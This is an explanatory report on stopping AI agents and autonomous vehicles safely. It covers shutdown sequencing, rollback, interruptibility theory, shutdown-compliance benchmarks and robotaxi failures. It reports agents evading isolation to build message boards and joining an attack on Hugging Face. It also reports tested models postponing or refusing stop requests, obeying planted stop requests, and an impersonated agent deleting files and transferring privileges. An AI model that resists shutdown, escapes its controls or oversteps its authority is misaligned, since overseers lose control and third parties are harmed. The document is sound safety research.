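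Airlock relies on all messages and actions passing through it, and assumes that agents do not adapt their behaviour to evade it. Real agents may not meet these conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Zhan and colleagues, the agents used their credentials for a shared software repository to create a message board. The monitoring system raised an alert, but nobody recognised its importance, and the test continued.

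Later, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had ended the runs and deleted the messages, but the new agents could presumably still write to the repository.

Perez therefore adds the agents' communication channel to the places where a halt may be needed. Hugging Face, the target, stopped the attack with its own defences without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. For the invoice agent, the equivalent of Hugging Face's defence would be the bank freezing the account.

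Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that authorised overseers should be able to stop a single action or an agent's whole run, and that the system should reliably track every process an agent has started or delegated. They also want a procedure for resuming safely if the stop proves unwarranted. Their proposal concerns large future networks of agents, but a harness with three helper agents needs the same record of started and delegated processes.

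They also recommend automatic circuit breakers that respond in stages, from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. An operator whose only option is a full stop may hesitate to use it on weak evidence. Slowing the invoice agent to one payment every ten minutes would do little harm if the alarm were false.

### The order of a shutdown

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other governance instruments and found none that specifies the order of steps for stopping an agent. But the order can be worked out from what each step depends on. The last column below shows the harm that swapping a step with the one above it can cause.

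| Step | For the invoice agent | Harm if it comes before the step above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse new work | The harness accepts no more invoices | (First step) |
| 2. Block new tool calls | The gateway to the bank refuses new payments | The harness accepts invoices it can no longer pay, and no clerk knows about them |
| 3. Cancel or finish queued calls | The harness withdraws payments it has not sent and waits for those in progress | The agent treats the cancelled payments as failures and requests them again |
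| 4. Stop delegated agents and scheduled jobs | The harness works through its list of helpers and timers | A helper ends while its payment is in progress, and nobody records the result |
| 5. Record uncertain outcomes | The harness asks the bank about unconfirmed payments and lists any that remain unclear | A helper using another company's system acts after the list is complete |
| 6. Save logs | The harness copies its records to storage that the agent cannot change | The saved copy omits the uncertain payments |
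| 7. Withdraw credentials | The bank cancels every key the agent or its helpers used | The harness can no longer upload its last records |
| 8. Confirm that activity has ceased | The supervisor checks the bank's list and the running processes | A delayed retry uses a valid key after the check has found nothing |

The most important feature of this order is that blocking comes before clearing the queue. Across their seven workflow tests and the smart-home service, Zhan and colleagues found that 76 harmful actions were still preventable when the alarm sounded. Agents had already issued only one of them. The other 75 were going to come from work that had not started yet, so an operator who emptied the queue first would have found very little in it.

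Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, use a similar order for a narrower problem, in which a user changes an instruction while a model is still working on the old one. Their system first removes the old work's permission to publish results, then limits how much longer it can run, and only then reclaims its memory. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through.

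The company withdraws credentials only at step 7 because the harness still needs them to cancel payments and ask the bank what happened, even though the agent loses its ability to act at step 2. If an attacker may have copied the keys, the company should cancel them immediately and accept that more outcomes will remain uncertain. A separate, read-only key for checking the account reduces that uncertainty.

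Credentials can also outlast the agent for more ordinary reasons. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse, and lists triggers for future actions among the things an agent keeps between sessions. Keys that expire after a few minutes unless the harness renews them are a useful precaution, because they lapse even if step 7 fails.

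Each step also needs a time limit. If a payment has not finished after, say, 30 seconds, the harness should add it to the list of uncertain outcomes and go to the next step. Otherwise, one unresponsive service could hold up the whole shutdown. The final check should be independent of the harness, because a harness that has lost its record of a running helper will report that none are running.

### When a stopped agent is in a safe state

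An agent can be completely inactive and still have left something dangerous behind. A workable definition of a safe state for an agent has three conditions:

1. Nothing acting on the agent's behalf can cause a new external effect.
2. Every external effect the agent began is complete, reversed or on a list of uncertain outcomes.
3. Whatever the agent has left behind can remain as it is, without unacceptable harm, until a named person deals with it.

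Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 supplier records to a new database, and someone stops it after 60,000. If the agent was only copying the records, the old database is still complete and the company can keep using it for weeks. If the agent was deleting each record from the old database after copying it, neither database is complete, and any program that uses only one of them will fail to find some suppliers. In both cases the agent is inactive and its log is accurate, which meets the first two conditions, but only the copying agent meets the third.

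An open trading position has a much shorter time limit. An agent might buy $1 million of shares and plan a second trade to protect against a fall in their price. If someone stops it between the two trades, a 3% fall costs the company $30,000, even though the agent has done nothing since. The agent may also have left an order that the exchange could carry out hours later, which would breach the first condition.

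When a trading agent is stopped partway through its trades, someone still has to make the position safe. They have to cancel the outstanding order, then either complete the protective trade, sell the shares or hand the position to a trader who will watch it. Selling everything is not necessarily the cautious choice. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent liquidates a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and reversing those trades would be slow, costly and incomplete.

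A promise the agent has made is the hardest kind of unfinished work to detect. Suppose the agent emails a supplier, promising to send a corrected delivery address by noon on Friday, and someone then stops the agent. The email arrived and the log records a success, so no tool call is unfinished. But the agent is in a safe state only until noon on Friday, because the supplier will send the goods to the wrong address if nobody follows up.

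A harness could list the agent's promises and their deadlines, and Ding and colleagues treat open commitments as part of an agent's state. But a list that relies on the agent to report its own promises will miss some, so a separate check of outgoing messages would be more reliable. The stop procedure should also record how long the safe state will last, because whoever finds the stopped agent may have weeks to act or only minutes.

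### Finishing the step, stopping at once or reversing

Letting an agent finish its current step corresponds to a category 1 stop on a machine, and stopping it at once corresponds to a category 0 stop. Finishing makes sense when the step is short and nobody doubts it, as with the current batch of 500 records in the database migration, but an immediate stop is better if the step is itself harmful or could go on indefinitely.

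Whether to reverse an agent's changes is a separate decision, made after the agent has stopped. Some changes are easy to reverse. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) point out in *Tracking State Footprints* that a snapshot can restore an agent's own files, and that the program coordinating several agents can undo changes to its own records. If the agent has released an external change, and not just prepared it, reversing it requires a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund for a payment.

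Software engineers call a series of steps a *saga* if each step has a compensating action. Suppose an agent orders a laptop, pays a $900 deposit, and emails a new employee that the laptop will arrive on Monday. To reverse these steps, the harness works backwards. It sends the employee a correction, requests a refund of the deposit, and then cancels the order. If it cancelled the order first, it might have no open order to claim the refund against.

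*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint, with compensating actions for everything the agent has done externally since then. The harness therefore needs the checkpoint and a list of those external actions, and each tool has to provide a way to offset its effects. The definition includes the qualification "if available", which matters in practice because a supplier may offer refunds for a purchase, but an email can't be unread.

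A compensating action can also fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns. The supplier might refuse the refund, or the harness might lose its connection halfway through the reversal and leave the company with a cancelled order and no deposit. A company should therefore treat a reversal as a separate task, with its own log and someone responsible for it. The reversal also has to happen before step 7 of the shutdown or use separate credentials.

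Uncertain outcomes are particularly dangerous to reverse. Suppose the trading agent's log does not show whether an order to sell 1,000 shares went through. If the harness assumes that it did and buys 1,000 shares to compensate, but the sale never happened, the company now owns 1,000 more shares than it wanted. The harness has to find out what happened before it compensates for anything. (Repeating an uncertain action has the same problem, which belongs to restarting.)

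Few agents can do any of this reliably. Ding and colleagues, who reviewed 435 works on agents that retain information between tasks, call rollback "the rarest capability". Delaying an action is often easier than reversing it. Perez suggests that the law could require an interval before certain actions become irreversible. For example, a transfer would wait before settlement, a deletion would stay recoverable and a message would wait for release. He would limit this requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

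The interval must be long enough for someone to notice the problem and for the stop command to arrive. In the main tests by Zhan and colleagues, 99% of control commands to the busiest site arrived within about 2.3 seconds. A ten-second interval is therefore long enough for an automatic monitor, but a person who checks the payments every hour needs an interval of more than an hour.

### Pausing or ending the agent

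Ending an agent discards at least some of the memory that pausing it would keep, and that memory can be valuable. Mraz and colleagues describe a coding agent that crashes after considering several possible changes but before writing any. The shared code is unharmed, but nothing records what the agent had decided. A replacement has to guess from whatever partial files remain or repeat the reasoning, which may come out differently even with the same model.

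A pause may stop less than the operator thinks. Agents often request several actions at once. In the five frameworks Khan tested that can ask for a person's approval before an action, only the action awaiting approval paused, and others requested at the same time went ahead. He ran four live models on three tasks chosen to provoke this problem, and an action that should have waited went ahead in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem is probably rarer in ordinary use, since the two models he tried on more realistic tasks mostly took consequential actions one at a time.

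*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes a pause more completely. The agent stops making changes, holds or cancels pending operations, saves a checkpoint, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit permission to resume. Testing is needed to show whether agents behave this way, but a harness that blocks tool calls can enforce most of this behavior even if they don't.

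When a paused agent resumes, its memory may no longer match the world. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents based on six models by interrupting them during web tasks to add, revise or withdraw an instruction. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to account for changes they had already made. A harness should therefore give a paused agent current information, such as a list of paid invoices, before letting it continue.

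Pausing an agent is appropriate when the question is about its task, such as whether a supplier's new address is correct. If the doubt is about the agent itself or its credentials, shutting the agent down is safer, because a paused agent keeps its suspect memory and its access. A pause should also have a time limit. For example, if nobody has checked the supplier's address by the end of the day, the harness should begin the full shutdown so that a clerk can take over the invoices due the next day.

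## Checking that an agent obeys a stop command

A harness can block tool calls whether or not the model cooperates. But many agents receive "stop" as text, and the model decides how to respond. The agent may never register the command, perhaps because the model takes it for ordinary data. It may also register the command and keep working, or obey someone who has no right to stop it. Most of the theory concerns agents that register the command but have a reason to continue.

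### How a learner can come to avoid interruption

Suppose an invoice agent learns by trial and error, and its developer gives it points for each batch of invoices it completes. A batch earns 10 points in the shared ledger but 8 in a private copy, which takes longer to use. The supervisor can see only the shared ledger, and stops half of the batches there for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. A stopped batch earns nothing, so batches in the shared ledger earn an average of 5 points (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0). The agent therefore learns to use the private copy, where the supervisor cannot stop it, although nobody gave it the goal of avoiding supervision. If stopped batches earned 12 points, it would learn to seek interruptions instead.

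Orseau and Armstrong (2016) prove in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that some learning algorithms do not have this problem. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values a choice by the best action available at the next step, even if the agent did something else. Finishing the batch was available and worth 10 points, so the shared ledger keeps its value of 10. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, instead uses the action that actually followed, so each forced halt lowers the shared ledger's estimated value towards 5.

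An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property if the interruptions leave the agent enough opportunities to try every action. A small change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

The proof treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's actions. If the developer records it as an event in the world, such as a batch that ended with no points, Q-learning will also learn to avoid it. The result does not cover a language model that reads about a coming shutdown and plans around it.

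### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers an agent that can act immediately, switch itself off or let a person decide. The agent aims to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is.

For example, an agent might estimate a 60% chance that sending some payments would be worth 10 points to the company and a 40% chance that it would cost 10. Sending them immediately is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the supervisor allows only the good payments, the average is 6 (0.6 × 10). Deferring is therefore worth 4 points more than acting alone. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action:

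E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting a person who knows *U* decide. The right side is the best the agent can expect if it decides alone. They differ only if the action could turn out either good or bad, so an agent that is certain which it will be gains nothing by deferring.

The result also depends on the supervisor's reliability. In the example, deferring stops being worthwhile if the supervisor makes the wrong decision more than 40% of the time. If the agent is 95% sure that the payments are good, the limit falls to 5%. A confident agent therefore has a reason to ignore a supervisor who makes occasional mistakes, even though its confidence may be mistaken. The agent also has a reason to defer only if waiting does little harm and its aim is to satisfy the person's preferences.

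### The trade-off between usefulness and indifference

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet some modest conditions. As Perez summarises them, such agents often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones, can strengthen this incentive.

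Suppose an agent values each day of work at 10 points and being off at 0. If it cares only about today, it would give up at most 10 points to keep running. If it cares equally about each of the next 30 days, it would give up as many as 300. Raising the value of being off to 400 would instead give the agent a reason to want someone to press the stop button. Both incentives disappear only when working and being off have exactly the same value, and any change in the value of the work makes them unequal again. An agent that valued every outcome equally would be indifferent to the button, but it would also have no reason to pay invoices correctly.

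One proposed solution is to rank obeying a stop command above every other goal. Perez, Benavoli and colleagues prove that an ordinary numerical penalty cannot express this rule, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. The theorems don't establish whether developers can reliably train language models to have either kind of preference.

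### Testing compliance during ordinary work

Earlier experiments found that some models resist shutdown in artificial scenarios, but did not show how common this is in practice. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary interruptions. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop and examined how the tested model responded.

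The recordings covered 50 software bug fixes, 50 command-line tasks and 50 coding sessions with real developers. Six versions of the request, each placed at ten positions in every recording, gave 9,000 planned tests for each of seven models. The model could stop, postpone the stop, refuse it or first check the request's *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

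Models postponed, refused or continued working in 0.8% of the bug-fix tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the developer sessions. These rates exclude replies that neither stopped nor attempted any work, such as empty or badly formatted ones, which made up another 6% of the command-line tests. An operator would need to know about these replies too, because the agent has not confirmed that it is stopping.

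Biyani and colleagues also ran 300 tests per model on the command-line tasks without the signature check. Their published comparison counts silent replies as failures only in the runs without the check, which exaggerates the difference. In the table below, any reply that did not register a stop counts as a failure in both sets of runs. The last column covers stop requests that the researchers planted in files and database results, where obeying is the failure.

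| Model | No stop registered, with signature check | No stop registered, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
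| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check the signature. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped much less often, possibly because the longer instructions gave it more ways to reply in the wrong format. Fable 5 never postponed, refused or kept working in 3,000 command-line tests with the signature check, but it failed to stop in 23% of the tests without it. A compliance rate therefore applies only to the model and harness tested, and a company that changes either should repeat the test.

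On the command-line tasks, the most common reason models gave for not complying was that the request looked suspicious. In other cases, they put the task first or replied that it was nearly finished. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine, then postponed the stop because it had not yet submitted a completed fix. Some failures look more like confusion about the commands. In 46% of the classified failures after a plain "stop now" in the developer sessions, the model accepted the stop but used the command for postponing it. Another AI model classified these reasons from the replies, and they may not be the real causes.

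Non-compliance also varied with the timing of the request. In the bug-fix tests, it rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, while in the command-line tests it was highest around the middle. A test that always interrupts at the same point could miss such failures.

All three sets of recordings concern software work. The harness blocked every task command the models issued after the stop request, so a reply of "stop" does not show that a running process would have ended. Because the tests begin when the request arrives, they would also miss an agent that had persuaded its operator not to send one.

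The models may also have recognised the tests. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 95% for the bug fixes and 98% for the command-line tasks. For the developer sessions, the average rose from 43% before the stop request to 79% after it, close to the 81% that the same judges gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. This suggests that the developer sessions are more realistic than the other two tests. But the estimates do not show whether the tested models themselves recognised a test. If models comply more often when they suspect one, failures could be more common in real use.

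### Testing compliance under pressure to continue

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* tests whether agents stay stopped when someone urges them to continue. Its 67 interruption scenarios simulate work such as dispensing medication or moving goods in a warehouse. Someone orders a stop, and a model playing a user then argues for continuing, perhaps because a deadline is close or the job is almost done. An agent fails if it carries out queued work or resumes without permission, even if it acknowledged the stop. The researchers ran each scenario twice on each of 12 models, once with a prompt that encouraged independent work and once with a warning about unsafe actions.

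Agents failed in 12% of the runs on average, according to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one of four models that judged the results. That average is a poor guide to any particular agent, because one agent failed in 91% of its runs, another in 25%, and each of the other ten in less than 10%.

The measured failure rate can also depend heavily on which model is the judge. With Llama 4 Maverick as judge, the rate was 85% for a related failure, in which an agent resists or delays a correction. With GPT-5.4, the study's main judge, the same failure was among the less common ones. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 in 78% of comparisons across all types of scenario. The study did not measure whether the tested models recognised that they were in a simulation.

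### Obeying someone with no right to stop the agent

A model that readily obeys stop requests can also be easy for an attacker to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of them, but it also ignored many genuine requests. Biyani and colleagues planted requests only in runs without the signature check, so they did not measure how much the check would have helped. The requests in their main tests all had genuine signatures, so those tests do not show how the models would treat a false one.

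*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how a stranger impersonated an agent's owner on the chat service Discord. The agent refused the stranger's requests in one channel and flagged the behaviour as suspicious. The stranger, whose display name now matched the owner's, then opened a private channel. In that channel the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or its own warnings, and it accepted the stranger as its owner.

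According to Perez, the agent then shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to the stranger. A caption in the study mentions only the agent preparing privileged actions, so it may not have completed all of them. The new channel had much the same effect as a restart that loses records, because the agent's suspicion existed only in the old conversation.

The study suggests putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, since a stranger cannot copy it by changing a display name. This would help, but the model would still have to check the ID, and it might not. In the command-line tests, models completed the signature check in only 47% of cases.

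### Enforcing the stop outside the model

Since a model acts only through other programs, those programs can verify and enforce a stop without relying on its judgement. For the invoice agent, this could work as follows:

1. The supervisor signs a stop command that names the agent, the task and the time.
2. The gateway to the bank checks the signature, and checks that this supervisor may stop this agent.
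3. The gateway blocks new payments, and the harness carries out the rest of the shutdown.
4. The harness informs the model, which can describe any unfinished work but cannot send payments.
5. The gateway stays closed until an authorised person signs a separate command to resume.

The signature on a stop command should cover the task and the time so that nobody can reuse an old command. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* recommends disabling the tools an agent would need to continue, in a way the agent cannot bypass.

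Strict authentication can prevent a person who notices a problem from stopping the agent, because they may not have the right key. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, and a company could likewise let any employee pause the invoice agent for ten minutes, since a needless pause would do little harm. Ending the agent, deleting its files or resuming it should require stronger proof of authority. In the Discord case, deleting files and transferring privileges were more dangerous than the shutdown. A trading agent might need stricter rules even for a pause, since stopping it between two trades can lose money.

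The model's behaviour still matters because an uncooperative agent may find a way around the gateway. A company should therefore test the whole system. It can send genuine, forged and expired commands at different points in a task, then check the bank's records to see whether payments stopped. A few dozen successful tests would not rule out a rare failure.

### What the agent leaves behind

Research on whether agents obey stop commands focuses mostly on incentives and includes little about the state in which the agent leaves its work. The off-switch game values switching the agent off at zero, but stopping the invoice agent in the middle of a payment can cost the company money. The rule proposed by Benavoli and colleagues works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. In *ShutdownMod*, the harness blocked the models' commands, so the tests could not show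 what a real stop would have left unfinished.

Whether an agent has disobeyed a stop command depends on what the command still allows it to do. Kimi K3 failed the test when it postponed a stop to submit a completed fix, although a category 1 stop might allow this. A company should decide in advance which actions its agents may still take after a stop command, such as recording the last payment, and treat anything else as a failure to stop.

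## Bringing vehicles and robots to a safe stop

Unlike the invoice agent, a car has to stop somewhere suitable, and a robot on two legs has to avoid falling over.

### How a self-driving vehicle falls back

When a self-driving vehicle can't continue its trip, it performs a *fallback* to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which the engineering society SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. In a Level 3 car, which drives itself only under certain conditions, a person in the driving seat may take over instead. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, must perform the fallback without relying on a person to take over.

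The fallback has four steps:

1. **Detect the problem.** The vehicle monitors its sensors, computers, brakes and connections, and checks for conditions it can't handle, such as a flooded road. If the checks are too sensitive, it will stop needlessly in traffic.
2. **Choose a manoeuvre.** It can pull over, stop in its lane or brake hard. The choice depends on what still works, since a car with a failed side sensor may not be able to change lanes safely.
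3. **Reach the minimal risk condition.** It stops, holds its brakes, turns on its hazard lights and alerts the company.
4. **Recover.** A remote assistant clears it to continue, or someone drives or tows it away.

"Minimal" means the lowest risk the vehicle can reach in the circumstances. That risk may still be high, depending largely on where the vehicle stops.

| Where the vehicle stops | What can go wrong | Better response, if it can still move |
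|---|---|---|
| At the kerb of a quiet street | Very little, and passengers can get out | Stay there |
| In the fast lane | Other drivers may hit it, and passengers cannot leave safely | Continue slowly to a shoulder or exit |
| In a junction | It blocks traffic in several directions | Clear the junction before stopping |
| In front of a fire engine | It delays the crew | Move aside, or let a firefighter move it |

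At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 70 metres to stop on a dry road. A driver who comes round a bend at that speed 50 metres behind a stationary robotaxi will probably hit it unless there is room to swerve.

Even stopping on the shoulder is not entirely safe. Truck drivers in the United States normally set out warning triangles when they do this, but a driverless truck has nobody to set them out. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), federal regulators have allowed Level 4 trucks to use warning beacons on the cab instead. A drivers' association objected that this relaxes safety standards.

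A stopped vehicle can also become harder to move. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, some Waymo robotaxis apparently ran out of battery in a traffic jam. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that staff and firefighters took several hours to clear them. A fallback plan therefore needs a time limit, as an agent's stop procedure does.

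### Cruise: moving again after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, then stopped. Moments later it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 11 km/h before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

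The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car's software had wrongly registered a side impact. Cruise had designed the software to move the car out of traffic after some side impacts. The software was no longer tracking the woman underneath the car.

Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But this depends on knowing that nobody is under the car or in its way. The Cruise car had already stopped, but wrong information led it to move again to reach a supposedly better position. A safer design would require positive evidence that the space around and beneath the car is clear before it moves again, though this would leave more cars in traffic after harmless bumps.

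California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay still after certain collisions. Federal regulators fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. Losing the permits eventually led the company to stop operating, according to the Cyprus Mail.

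### Waymo: too many requests for help

Many robotaxi companies employ *remote assistants*, people in an office who answer questions from vehicles or help them when they have trouble. Waymo's software keeps control of the driving while the assistant answers.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports a peak of 130,000 customers without power. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

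Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

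The driving rule therefore worked thousands of times, but the assistants could not answer the cars' confirmation requests fast enough. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The arrangement assumed that assistants could keep up even when a large part of the fleet needed them at once. Waymo did not publish how many requests there were, how long the delays lasted or how many cars got stuck, so outsiders cannot check how much of the disruption came from slow answers.

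As the blackout continued, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service the next day and then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check in some cases where one might have been useful.

The DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident, but no official finding about its cause had appeared by December 2026. The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to cars entering construction zones. A recall later that month is more relevant to power cuts. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're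 Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* says it covers problems at junctions where someone is directing traffic by hand, as police did during the blackout.

### How a backlog stops a fleet

Remote assistance can quickly become overloaded. Suppose a company has 800 vehicles and 20 assistants, and each answer takes two minutes (these figures are illustrative, not Waymo's). The assistants can answer 600 requests an hour (20 × 30).

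On an ordinary day, each of the 800 vehicles sends a request every two hours. The assistants receive 400 requests an hour, fewer than the 600 they can handle. During a blackout, each vehicle sends four requests an hour, for a total of 3,200, so the backlog initially grows by 2,600 an hour, or about 43 a minute.

The backlog can't grow at that rate for long if a vehicle has to wait for an answer before moving, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. It levels off when the vehicles still driving send requests as fast as the assistants can answer them. At 4 requests an hour each, 150 vehicles send the 600 requests an hour that the assistants can handle. The other 650 vehicles are stopped in the road, and each waits about 65 minutes for an answer. If requests arrive evenly, about 410 vehicles are already waiting after the first 15 minutes.

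The company would need 107 assistants to keep up with the original 3,200 requests, or it could reduce the rate to 0.75 requests an hour per vehicle. One way to reduce the rate is to let an assistant answer once for a whole district, for example by confirming that every traffic light there is out, but a wrong answer could then reach every car there.

The company also has to decide what a vehicle does if it gets no answer. Waiting indefinitely in a junction is a poor default. A vehicle could send its request before it enters the junction, and pull over nearby if it has no answer after 30 seconds. When the backlog passes a set limit, the company could stop accepting new passengers and begin parking cars while there is still room.

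The Cyprus Mail quotes two specialists who see the blackout as a warning about larger emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Both specialists would require additional permits for fleets above a certain size. If an earthquake also damaged the mobile network, extra assistants would not help.

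### Wuhan: stopping where they were

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, operated hundreds of cars in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that some had stopped in the road. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that more than 100 stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides.

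One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Another, quoted in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, could not get through on the emergency button or the car's telephone. After nearly two hours, his car drove itself to the shoulder. At least one car was therefore mechanically able to reach a better place to stop, but it is unclear why it had not done so earlier.

Police and company staff had to evacuate the cars one by one and tow them away, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). They finished the evacuation in the early hours of 1 April. Several drivers ran into the stationary cars, but police reported no injuries.

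Police blamed a "system malfunction", and two more specific explanations have circulated since. Carscoops (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, summarising other outlets, presents this as the investigation's preliminary conclusion. A commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), instead says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped them in place.

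Neither explanation is official. Wuhan's transport authority had promised to publish its findings, but the cause and remedies were still undisclosed in early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). No official report was known as of December.

Under either explanation, one event affected many cars at once, and they stopped in their lanes instead of pulling out of traffic. If engineers ordered the cars to stop, the order was an unsafe control action, because a command that is harmless in a depot is dangerous on a ring road. If the connection failed, the designers had assumed that stopping in place was an acceptable response to losing it. The emergency telephone line and the recovery staff could not cope with so many stopped cars.

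The government responded by suspending new robotaxi permits nationwide and ordering safety reviews. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that the industry-wide review ended in late June and that the issuing of permits was gradually resuming in July. By August, people in some outer districts of Wuhan could book rides again.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

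Analyzing these stops one car at a time could have missed the main danger in San Francisco and Wuhan. Suppose a company has 500 cars, and each makes an unplanned stop once in 1,000 hours of operation. If the stops are independent, the company can expect one about every two hours. Three recovery crews that each need half an hour per car will have little to do.

Now suppose a shared server fails once in 1,000 hours and stops every car. The rate per car is the same, but all 500 stop at once, roughly every six weeks if the service runs day and night. The three crews together can clear six cars an hour, so they would need more than three days to clear the roads. Both companies would score the same against a safety target expressed as stops per vehicle-hour.

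Cars can also block each other's recovery, as some robotaxis did in San Francisco. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that someone may have to free particular cars before others can move. This is difficult if assistants treat each car as a separate case.

The analyst should therefore list everything the vehicles share, such as their software version, maps, mobile network, servers, assistants and tow trucks, and ask what would happen if each one failed for every vehicle at the busiest time of day. The list should also include commands sent to the whole fleet. A company could restrict a data-collection command to parked cars and send it to five cars before sending it to 500.

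An emergency stop for the whole fleet is harder to design. If a software update has made the brakes unreliable, sending the stop command in small batches leaves dangerous cars on the road for longer. But stopping every car immediately would repeat what happened in Wuhan. The command could instead make each car slow down and leave traffic at the first suitable place. Cars would stop immediately only for faults that make even this too dangerous.

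### What the rules require

China's new mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* says the standard specifies when a vehicle must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out. Under an early draft from February, described in Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), a Level 3 car whose driver failed to respond would move to a place where it would not hinder traffic.

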